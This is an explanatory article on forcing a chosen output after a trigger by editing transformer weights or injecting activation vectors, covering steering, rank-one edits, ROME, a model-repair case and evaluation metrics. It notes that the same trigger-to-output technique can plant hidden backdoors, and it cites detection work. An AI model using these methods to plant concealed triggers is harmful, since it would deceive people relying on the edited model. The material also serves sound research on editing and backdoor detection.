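# Editing transformer weights and activations to force a chosen output on a trigger: how it works, how far it generalises and what it breaks

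## What does it mean to force an output on a trigger?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments over a very large body of text. Anyone who has the weights can also edit them directly, or leave them unchanged and alter the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it runs. Either method can make a chosen input produce a chosen output without ordinary training.

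One harmless benchmark task, from *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026), is to make a small model predict "violin" after "ladder". The paper sets this task for open models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. Here "ladder" is the trigger and "violin" is the forced output. An unedited model would follow "ladder" with something like "to", "and" or a full stop, and "violin" would have almost no chance. The edit has to make the model predict "violin" after "ladder" without changing its output anywhere else, such as after "chair" or a line of Python.

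People do this for different reasons. Much of the research aims to correct facts, because a model's knowledge stops with its training data and retraining takes far more computation than rewriting one association. Others want to repair a fault that appears only on certain inputs. A company can mark a model as its own by planting a secret phrase with a fixed reply, then try the phrase on a suspected copy. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues edited weights to test the theory that a model recalls facts in its middle layers. If it does, rewriting one of those layers should change the fact. The same operation can plant hidden behaviour (a backdoor), so some of the evidence on reliability and side effects comes from security research.

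### From a word to a prediction

A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most of the editing experiments in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model whose vectors each have 896 entries. The vector at each position passes through the layers in order, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, so whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

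Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head working at one position scores that position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds a transformed mix of the vectors it finds there. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, with no access to its neighbours. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps, for the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, as

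$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities: $p(t) = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$.

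Because the components only add to the stream, each logit is a sum of separate contributions, and an extra contribution can change which token has the highest logit. Suppose that after "ladder" the leading candidate "to" has a logit of 9 and "violin" has 2. Adding a vector whose dot product is 8 with the "violin" column and 0 with the "to" column raises "violin" to 10, which puts it first. If those were the only two candidates, its probability would be about 73%. Reaching 99% would take a lead of 4.6, so the dot product with the "violin" column would have to be 11.6 instead of 8. In a real vocabulary, with tens of thousands of other tokens, it has to be larger still.

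Models rescale the vector before each block and before the unembedding, so the contributions in this sum add up exactly only if we hold the rescaling fixed. A vector that enters at an early layer also passes through all the later layers, which may amplify or cancel it.

"Ladder" followed immediately by "violin" is an easy case because the same position holds the trigger and produces the prediction. If the trigger were a two-word phrase, or stood ten words back, attention would first have to carry information from earlier positions to the one that produces the prediction. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper, derives the general result that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

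### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the first matrix as a list of keys and the second as a list of values:

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. The dot product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the incoming vector $x$ matches the neuron's key $k_i$. The function $f$, which in their model turns negative numbers into zero, converts this into the neuron's activation, and the layer adds the value $v_i$ multiplied by that activation to the residual stream. If a neuron's dot product is 5 after "ladder" and negative everywhere else, the neuron adds $5v_i$ after "ladder" and nothing elsewhere. If $v_i$ also raises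 the "violin" logit enough, this neuron alone can make the model output "violin" after "ladder".

Trained neurons are less clear-cut than that. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 passages of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern in the passages for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

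The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top token with the next word in the passage that most strongly activated the matching key. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but far too low to show that each neuron produces one particular word. A layer's output also combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. A handmade "ladder" neuron would have to outweigh hundreds of others active at the same time.

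Editing papers often use "key" in a slightly different sense. Meng and colleagues use it for the whole pattern of neuron activations that an input produces, which the second matrix as a whole maps to a value. Both senses are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" inside attention heads.

### Where an edit can go

Activation injection adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The weights don't change, so removing the extra code restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach steering and lists its reversibility among its strengths. A "violin" vector added at every position pushes the model towards "violin" everywhere, so the surrounding program has to detect the trigger, "ladder", and add the vector only there.

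An edit to feed-forward weights can include its own trigger condition, because the key determines when the value is added to the residual stream. Anyone who copies the model's weights also copies the edit. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, edits these weights.

Attention weights allow a different kind of gate. One set of matrices in a head determines which positions it attends to and another determines what it copies from them, so an edit could make a head attend to "ladder" anywhere in the preceding text and write the "violin" vector at the current position. A head's attention shares always sum to one, so more attention to "ladder" means less to everything else, which can disrupt the head's original function.

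### What "exact" demands

Many forced outputs, such as names, dates and sentences, are longer than one word. Whether the model produces them exactly depends on decoding, the rule that turns its probabilities into text.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it produces the full string only if each token ranks first, given the trigger and the string's earlier tokens. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Pythia 12B correctly reproduced 36 tokens of a passage from its training text. The next correct token ranked second, so the greedy output drifted away from the passage, although every remaining token would have ranked first if the model had produced that one.

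Under sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probability, and the probabilities multiply:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \text{trigger}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(y_j \mid \text{trigger}, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it produces a 20-token string in full with probability 0.82 and a 100-token string with probability 0.37. To get a 20-token string right 99% of the time, each token needs a probability of about 0.9995. Decoding settings change these probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, and top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable. A claim that an output is exact therefore means little without the decoding settings.

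The two standards can give different results for the same string. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 1 13B was prompted with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens gave the true continuation with probability 0.143, or about one time in seven. Greedy decoding gave a near copy, which would have scored zero on exact match. The result also depends on how many tries a test allows and how many must succeed. A string with probability 0.82 turns up at least once in three tries 99% of the time, but in all three only 55% of the time.

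Even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services give varying answers at temperature zero, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences in output to the batch size and to the number and version of the graphics processors. The variation comes from small rounding differences, so it should matter mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. An edit that leaves "violin" barely ahead may therefore work in one run and fail in another.

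### Four tests of an edit

The hit rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the forced output appears. Researchers also call it efficacy, reliability, edit success or attack success rate, and they count it in different ways. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, record a hit when the model's most probable next token matches the first token of the target. This can be enough for a short target such as "violin", but it checks only the beginning of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Another common method gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step and counts the share of target tokens it predicts correctly, so an output with 19 of 20 tokens correct scores 95% even though the full string is wrong. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that average success fell from about 96% under the usual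 tests to 38.5% when edited models had to answer questions under realistic conditions. Their realistic test changed several things at once, but they attribute most of the inflation in the usual scores to supplying the correct tokens and cutting the output off at the target's length.

The hit rate, however you count it, doesn't measure whether the model produces the output only on the trigger. A model that outputs "violin" after every word, including "ladder", scores 100%.

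Success under paraphrase is the hit rate on wordings that the edit did not use. Yang and colleagues pair "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and an edited fact should hold for both. For a word association, the experimenter has to choose which variants count as the trigger. "Ladder" with a capital letter probably should count, but the experimenter should decide before testing whether "stepladder" does.

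Leakage is any change on inputs that the edit was not meant to affect. Papers usually report the absence of leakage, which they call locality or specificity, and it is easy to measure badly. Meng and colleagues asked edited models about unrelated facts. The unedited model got 24.2% right, and models edited by seven different methods got between 23.2% and 24.9%. They did not take this as proof that the edits were safe. Damage tends to fall on closely related subjects, which unrelated questions seldom test, so "staircase" and "rung" are better probes for the "ladder" edit than "Paris".

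Fixed answer keys cause a further problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave a standard set of such questions to an unedited Llama 3 model. Its answers agreed with the key on only about a third of them, and even within that third a strict token match passed just 0.5%. A test that an untouched model fails this badly can hardly show what an edit changed. They argue for comparing the model with itself, by measuring how far its next-token probabilities on an unrelated query $q$ move between the original weights $\theta$ and the edited weights $\theta^*$:

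$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(q)\big).$$

The quantity is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

General ability is the model's competence at everything else. The usual measure is perplexity on ordinary text, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Benchmarks supplement perplexity. For example, Skianis and Likas also report results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

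Four idealised models show why an edit needs all of these tests:

| Model | Hit rate | Other wordings | Leakage | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | about 0% | about 0% | none | intact |
| Always says "violin" | 100% | 100% | total | destroyed |
| Responds only to one memorised sentence ending in "ladder" | 100% on that sentence | about 0% | none | intact |
| The edit one wants | near 100% | near 100% | none | intact |

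Moreira and Lumburovska score a word association by multiplying three terms: the hits, the absence of false hits, and the absence of any rise in loss on ordinary text. A model that answers everything with "violin" therefore gets zero. Averaging the columns instead would give the second model half marks.

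## How does injecting a vector into the activations compare with editing weights?

Activation injection is closely related to editing the weights of a feed-forward layer. The simplest such edit also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled at each token by the activations of the layer's neurons.

### Building a vector and adding it

The usual recipe starts with two sets of texts that differ in the property one wants to control. For "violin", the first set could contain texts that are about to continue with "violin", and the second could contain similar texts that are about to continue with something else. The experimenter runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer, averages the vectors in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

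$$d = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share. Any consistent difference stays in the vector, including unintended ones, so if all the "violin" texts describe concerts, $u$ will also push the model towards concerts. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 edited a small model that reads images and text. Claude built a "be concise" vector from long answers to maths questions and short rewrites of them. The first version also made the model skip its reasoning, and its score on practice questions fell from 0.266 to 0.141.

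The injection itself is one addition, at a chosen layer and position, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha u.$$

How well an injected vector works depends on where in a text the activations used to build it were read. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models with 7 to 9 billion weights mention concepts such as cats or coffee while answering unrelated questions, or answer in a certain style. Vectors read from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour succeeded 19.8% of the time. For the concept "dog", a good source was the final word of an unfinished sentence such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". These figures are the best that each source achieved over a range of layers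 and strengths, and a mention anywhere in the answer counted as success, which is easier to achieve than one exact token at one exact place.

The strength $\alpha$ has to fall within a workable range. In the "ladder" example, "violin" trails "to" by 7 logits. If each unit of $\alpha$ raises the "violin" logit by 1, greedy decoding leaves the text unchanged at $\alpha = 5$ and switches to "violin" at $\alpha = 8$.

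Far above that, $\alpha u$ is much longer than $x$, so rescaling leaves the later layers with nearly the same input whatever the text contained. The output then tends to become repetitive. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) got degenerate text in early tests when they doubled a "brevity" component in every layer, and had to set a separate strength for each layer. Ye and colleagues guarded against the same failure by counting a success only if the answer was still readable.

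### Adding it only on the trigger

A plain text search can find a literal trigger such as "ladder", but not a topic or a type of document, which no fixed string identifies. Conditional steering tests the activations instead. A second vector $c$, built from texts with and without the trigger, measures whether the trigger is present, and the program injects $u$ only if the result passes a threshold $\theta$:

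$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + \alpha u & \text{if } c\cdot x > \theta,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $c\cdot x$ is 4 after "ladder", 3 after "stepladder" and 0.5 after "chair", a threshold of 2 adds the steering vector after both "ladder" and "stepladder", while a threshold of 3.5 adds it only after "ladder". Lee and colleagues (2025) used conditional steering to try to make a model refuse some requests and answer the rest.

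The document-reading experiments of Hennara and colleagues show how much a gate can matter. Their model often transcribed a page as web code because of the first token of its answer. Pushing towards the right format at every position changed the most probable token at about 1% of positions and lowered the score, while the same push at the first answer token alone changed it at 0.05% of positions and raised the score. On Arabic pages, the push needed to act only on the first token and only if the page held prose instead of a table. The information needed to do this was available, because a linear test on the activations separated the two kinds of page almost perfectly. These were weight edits, but an ungated injection would face the same problem.

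### A rank-one edit is an injection

Write the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as $W$, with each neuron's value as a column $w_j$. For neuron activations $h$, the layer then adds $Wh = \sum_j h_j w_j$ to the residual stream. A rank-one edit adds the outer product $uv^\top$, where $u$ has one entry for each entry of the residual stream and $v$ has one for each neuron. Then

$$(W + uv^\top)h = Wh + (v\cdot h)\,u.$$

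The edited layer still computes its original output, but it also injects $u$ at every token with strength $v\cdot h$. The vector $u$ determines what the edit adds, and $v$ determines how much of it each token receives. The fact-editing method ROME also makes an edit of this form, and it computes both vectors from the fact it is meant to change.

A layer with three neurons is enough to show what $v$ can do. The last two columns of the table give the strength of the injection for two choices of $v$:

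| Text ends in | Activations $h$ | $v = (1.6, 0, 0)$ | $v = (0, 0, 8)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "ladder" | (5, 0, 1) | 8 | 8 |
| "stepladder" | (2, 0, 1) | 3.2 | 8 |
| "chair" | (0, 4, 1) | 0 | 8 |

With $v = (1.6, 0, 0)$, the edit reads a neuron that responds to ladders, so it adds the 8 points "violin" needs after "ladder" and none after "chair". Because the edit has no threshold, it also adds some of those points after "stepladder". With $v = (0, 0, 8)$, it reads a neuron with constant activation, so the result is an ordinary ungated injection. Real layers have thousands of neurons, few of which respond to one word alone, so a useful $v$ has to combine several.

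*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) turns weight changes into steering vectors. The effect of a weight change on the activations varies with the input, so the method approximates it to first order and averages it over a sample of inputs. The averaging produces a single fixed vector and discards any gating that limited the weight change's effect to certain inputs.

### Which injections fold into weights

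Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the general rule. An intervention folds exactly into a neighbouring linear layer if it is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix $M$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. For a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b_0$ (a constant vector that some layers add to their output),

$$M(Wh + b_0) + b = (MW)h + (Mb_0 + b).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer with new weights and a new bias, so it runs at the original speed in standard software with no extra code.

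Removing or scaling a direction needs only the matrix. To remove a fraction $a$ of the component along $u$, set $M = I - a\,uu^\top$, which gives

$$W' = W - a\,u\,(u^\top W).$$

This is again a rank-one edit, with $v = -a\,W^\top u$, so the strength of the injection depends on how much the layer was already writing along $u$. This edit changes only one layer's contribution. Removing the direction from the whole stream, as Glass and colleagues did, requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings and the attention outputs.

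Forcing a new output requires a push towards the target, so neither scaling nor removal is much use. Scaling multiplies what is already there, and if no layer writes the "violin" direction after "ladder", any multiple of it is still zero. Removal can suppress "to", but the softmax then redistributes the freed probability among the remaining tokens, and the runner-up, perhaps "and", becomes the most likely. Hennara and colleagues saw this in five of their six tasks. In one of them, suppressing about 70 unwanted markup tokens raised the space character by 17 logits.

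The obvious way to inject a vector is to add a constant offset, giving $x + \alpha u$. Written as $Mx + b$, this makes $M$ the identity and puts the whole change in $b$, so the layer needs a bias term to hold it, which many models lack. Glass and colleagues conclude that weights cannot absorb such an offset.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found a near-exact way around this in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model whose linear layers have no biases. One activation in the model's attention layers is a real example of the third neuron in the table above, averaging −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067. Adding a vector $\Delta$ to the weight column that this activation multiplies therefore adds about $-2.688\,\Delta$ at every position, with a typical variation of 2.5%.

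Syed trained a few of the model's weights to make it finish its reasoning, and found that the largest gradients clustered on four nearly constant activations in the first three layers. He then trained only the four matching weight columns and compared the result with adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model's activations. On 96 maths problems, the fixed vectors scored 45.8%, the edited columns 42.7% and the unedited model alone 11.5%. The first two scores were close, but the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and 69 with the edit.

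The threshold in conditional steering isn't affine, so it doesn't fold into a linear layer either. A weight edit can still implement a threshold by using a neuron's non-linear function, and Claude built such a neuron for the Arabic pages.

### How GPT-6 Astra repaired the reasoning loops

The best-known edit of this type also began with Qwen3.5-0.8B. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, in its "thinking" mode, it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's maths by editing its weights, without gradients or a training loop. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of the unedited model's answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

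Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed Astra's steps from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight and took the difference of the average residual streams at one layer, which gave a loop direction $u$. It then changed columns of the feed-forward output matrices in layers 15 and 19:

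$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ a column no longer writes anything along $u$. At $\alpha = 6$ a column that used to write $+a$ along $u$ writes $-5a$, so the activity that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away. Astra tested several versions, each on a fresh batch of training problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 9% |
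| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

Small gaps in this table are unreliable because the batches differed, but the random direction is far enough behind to show that the choice of $u$ mattered and that just disturbing the two layers would not have been enough. For the final edit, Astra edited only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along $u$ on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

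When Syed compared the released model with the original, he found that the change in each layer was almost exactly a rank-one edit, with the strength of 6 that Barry describes. The edit is only weakly gated, because the 64 neurons write just 40% to 56% more along $u$ in looping text than in answers that finish. It therefore still acts on healthy reasoning at roughly two-thirds of its full strength. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego class the edit as activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved it by training the vector that sets the strength. They also found that Astra's short handwritten texts gave a much better direction than the model's own answers.

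### The same repair as a linear program

Finding $u$ took Astra 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error. Barry noticed that this second part has a standard mathematical form. The push at token $t$ is $v\cdot h_t$, which is linear in $v$, so one can write down the pushes one wants as linear inequalities and let a solver find the smallest $v$ that satisfies them:

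$$\begin{aligned}
\min_v\ & \sum_j |v_j| \\
\text{subject to}\ & v\cdot h_t \le -\delta && \text{for looping tokens,}\\
& |v\cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon && \text{for productive tokens.}
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping, and the second keeps the push on healthy text close to zero. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of $v$ to exactly zero, so solving the program also selects the columns. On real data no $v$ meets every condition, so the program adds a penalty for each violation instead.

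The same program would work for forcing an output, with the sign reversed. In the three-neuron example, the constraints would be $v\cdot h \ge 8$ after "ladder" and $|v\cdot h| \le 0.5$ after "chair". The always-active neuron can't meet both alone, because it would push equally hard after both words. The smallest vector that meets both constraints is $v = (1.6, 0, 0)$, which uses only the ladder neuron. If "stepladder" must stay unaffected too, it gets the same constraint as "chair", and the solver has to look for a combination of neurons that separates "stepladder" from "ladder".

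Barry kept eight columns in each layer, solved again and tested the edits on data that he had not used for fitting. He tried Astra's direction and also one that he computed from the model's own answers, using a simple detector of repeated text to label them:

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school maths) | IFEval | Changed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | none |
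| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

The linear program matched Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights, and each solve took about a minute. The program relied on Astra's choice of layers, although *Tree-Ising* (2026), which describes another repair of the same model, identifies layers 15 and 19 by measuring how much each feed-forward layer writes along the loop direction. The detector's direction did slightly worse than Astra's, by about four points on MATH-500, which agrees with the finding about handwritten texts.

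Barry also reports that a steering vector repairs the looping without changing the weights. This makes sense because nearly every answer looped, so a push away from looping helped almost everywhere and a precise gate could add only limited benefit. By contrast, an edit that forces "violin" after "ladder" should do nothing on almost every token of ordinary text. The loop repair is therefore good evidence that a rank-one edit can change behaviour strongly, but weak evidence that such an edit can act only on a trigger.

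### How much of the gain was real?

Qwen's developers ship the model with thinking mode off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model, with thinking off and the same token limit, scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500. Astra's 48.1% is within that range, so the edit brought a broken mode up to the level of the default mode, which already worked.

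Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, also concludes that the model had a looping problem and was not simply bad at maths. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects to the description of the method, since Astra worked through Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer would. Takehi and colleagues agree with their critics on the central point, that an edit could remove an obstacle to an existing ability but could not supply a missing one. They reached this conclusion after trying the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its maths score moved from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

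The size of the gain also depends on the settings. The original test allowed 32,768 tokens and used a presence penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared and so discourages repetition. Syed ran the released model with shorter limits and no penalty:

| MATH-500 setting | Unedited | Astra's edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking on, 32,768 tokens, penalty (original test) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
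| Thinking on, about 8,000 tokens, no penalty | 15.6% | 24.0% |
| Thinking on, about 4,000 tokens, no penalty | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Thinking off | 41.0% | 37.2% |

Much of the difference comes from the token limit. When Syed repeated the original test, the edited model finished with a correct answer on 52.1% of attempts, but only 27.5% did so within the first 16,000 tokens. The small drop with thinking off could be due to chance.

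Syed also used ordinary training on only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, which raised the thinking-mode score at 4,000 tokens to 42.9%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%, but training 139,750 random weights, about as many as Astra edited, gave 43.4%. For this fault, changing 0.016% of the model's weights was enough that their location hardly mattered.

Astra's edit still had an effect that Syed's did not. At the full token limit it beat his by about six points, and combining it with his larger edit at half strength gave 62.2%. Syed chose that strength from three by testing on the same 500 problems, so the exact figure is biased upwards, but the combination beat Astra's edit alone by more than seven points at both of the weaker strengths. A thinking mode that works properly does seem to help more than switching thinking off.

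Hennara and colleagues tested the limit on ability with tasks that had no single fault to remove. On English handwriting, Claude noticed that the reference transcriptions put a space before each punctuation mark, and a rank-one edit that added these spaces cut the word error rate by 40%. The character error rate barely changed, because the model was reading the same letters as before. On Arabic handwriting, the model often could not read the letters. The right token had a probability of 0.269, and Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's first choice would raise this to only 0.30.

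## How does a rank-one edit tie an output to a trigger?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) computes both vectors of a rank-one edit from a single fact. Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". If the edit changes the object to "Paris", the subject is the trigger and "Paris" is the forced output.

ROME relies on a theory of how the model recalls such a fact. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing: they garbled the subject, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The middle feed-forward layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject. According to the theory, those layers add facts about the tower to the residual stream when the model reaches "Needle", and attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. ROME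 changes what one middle layer adds at "Needle".

### Finding the key and the value

As before, $W$ is the second matrix of the feed-forward layer. ROME first needs a key $k_*$ that represents the subject. It runs the model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and reads the neuron activations at the last token. These vary with the words that come before, so it repeats the run with 50 random prefixes $x_j$, each two to ten tokens long and written by the model itself, and takes the average:

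$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

The value $v_*$ is the output that the layer should give for this key. ROME finds it by gradient descent, although it adjusts only this one vector and leaves the weights alone. It runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", replaces the layer's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

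Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $o_*$ is "Paris", $p$ is the prompt and $p'$ is the text "Space Needle is a". The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable after each random prefix. The second term penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

Adding $v_* - Wk_*$ to the residual stream at one layer, at the token "Needle", makes the model output "Paris". ROME's remaining step is to store this activation injection in $W$.

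### Solving for the new weights

Many matrices send $k_*$ to $v_*$. ROME chooses the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. If $\Delta$ is the change to $W$ and $k$ is the key of a random token of ordinary text, the problem is

$$\min_\Delta\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*.$$

The average depends on the text only through the matrix $C = \mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some unknown vector $\Lambda$, and therefore $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Substituting this into the constraint fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

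$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula from the slightly different assumption that $W$ is already the least-squares fit to all the keys and values the layer stores.

The first factor, $v_* - Wk_*$, is the difference between the output we want for the subject and the layer's current output. It determines what the edit adds to the layer's output.

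The second factor, $C^{-1}k_*$, is the gate. Its dot product with the neuron activations sets the strength of the edit at each token. The simplest gate would be $k_*$ itself, but multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of $k_*$ that are common in ordinary text and enlarges the unusual parts, so the strength depends mainly on what distinguishes the subject. ROME estimates $C$ once per layer from Wikipedia text, using 100,000 random samples according to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024).

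The denominator is a single number that makes the strength exactly 1 at $k_*$. If it is unusually small, the change to the weights becomes very large, which is one way a single edit can ruin a model.

In GPT-2 XL, $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so the edit alters about ten million weights, but two vectors with 8,000 numbers in total describe the whole change. This simple structure also makes the edit easy to spot. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the forced output from the edited weights alone with up to 99% accuracy.

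### The leakage ratio

Applying the edited matrix to any other key $k$ gives

$$W'k = Wk + \rho(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \rho(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The edit therefore adds the same vector to every input's output, scaled by that input's leakage ratio $\rho$. A ratio of 1 gives the full change, 0 gives none, and a negative ratio pushes the output the opposite way. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same ratio and interprets it geometrically. Multiplying all keys by $C^{-1/2}$ makes ordinary keys spread equally in all directions. The leakage ratio is the overlap between the input's key and the trigger's key after this rescaling, so the edit leaves an input's output unchanged only if the two rescaled keys are at right angles.

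Suppose a layer has two neurons and $C = \text{diag}(4,1)$, so that on ordinary text the first neuron's average squared activation is four times the second's. Let the trigger's key be $k_* = (1,1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25, which gives $\rho(k) = 0.2k_1 + 0.8k_2$. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix gives $\rho(k) = 0.5k_1 + 0.5k_2$. The last column assumes that the full change raises the "violin" logit by 8, as in the "ladder" example.

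| Key | Leakage ratio with $C$ | Leakage ratio with the identity | Points added to "violin" with $C$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1)$, the trigger | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| $(2, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

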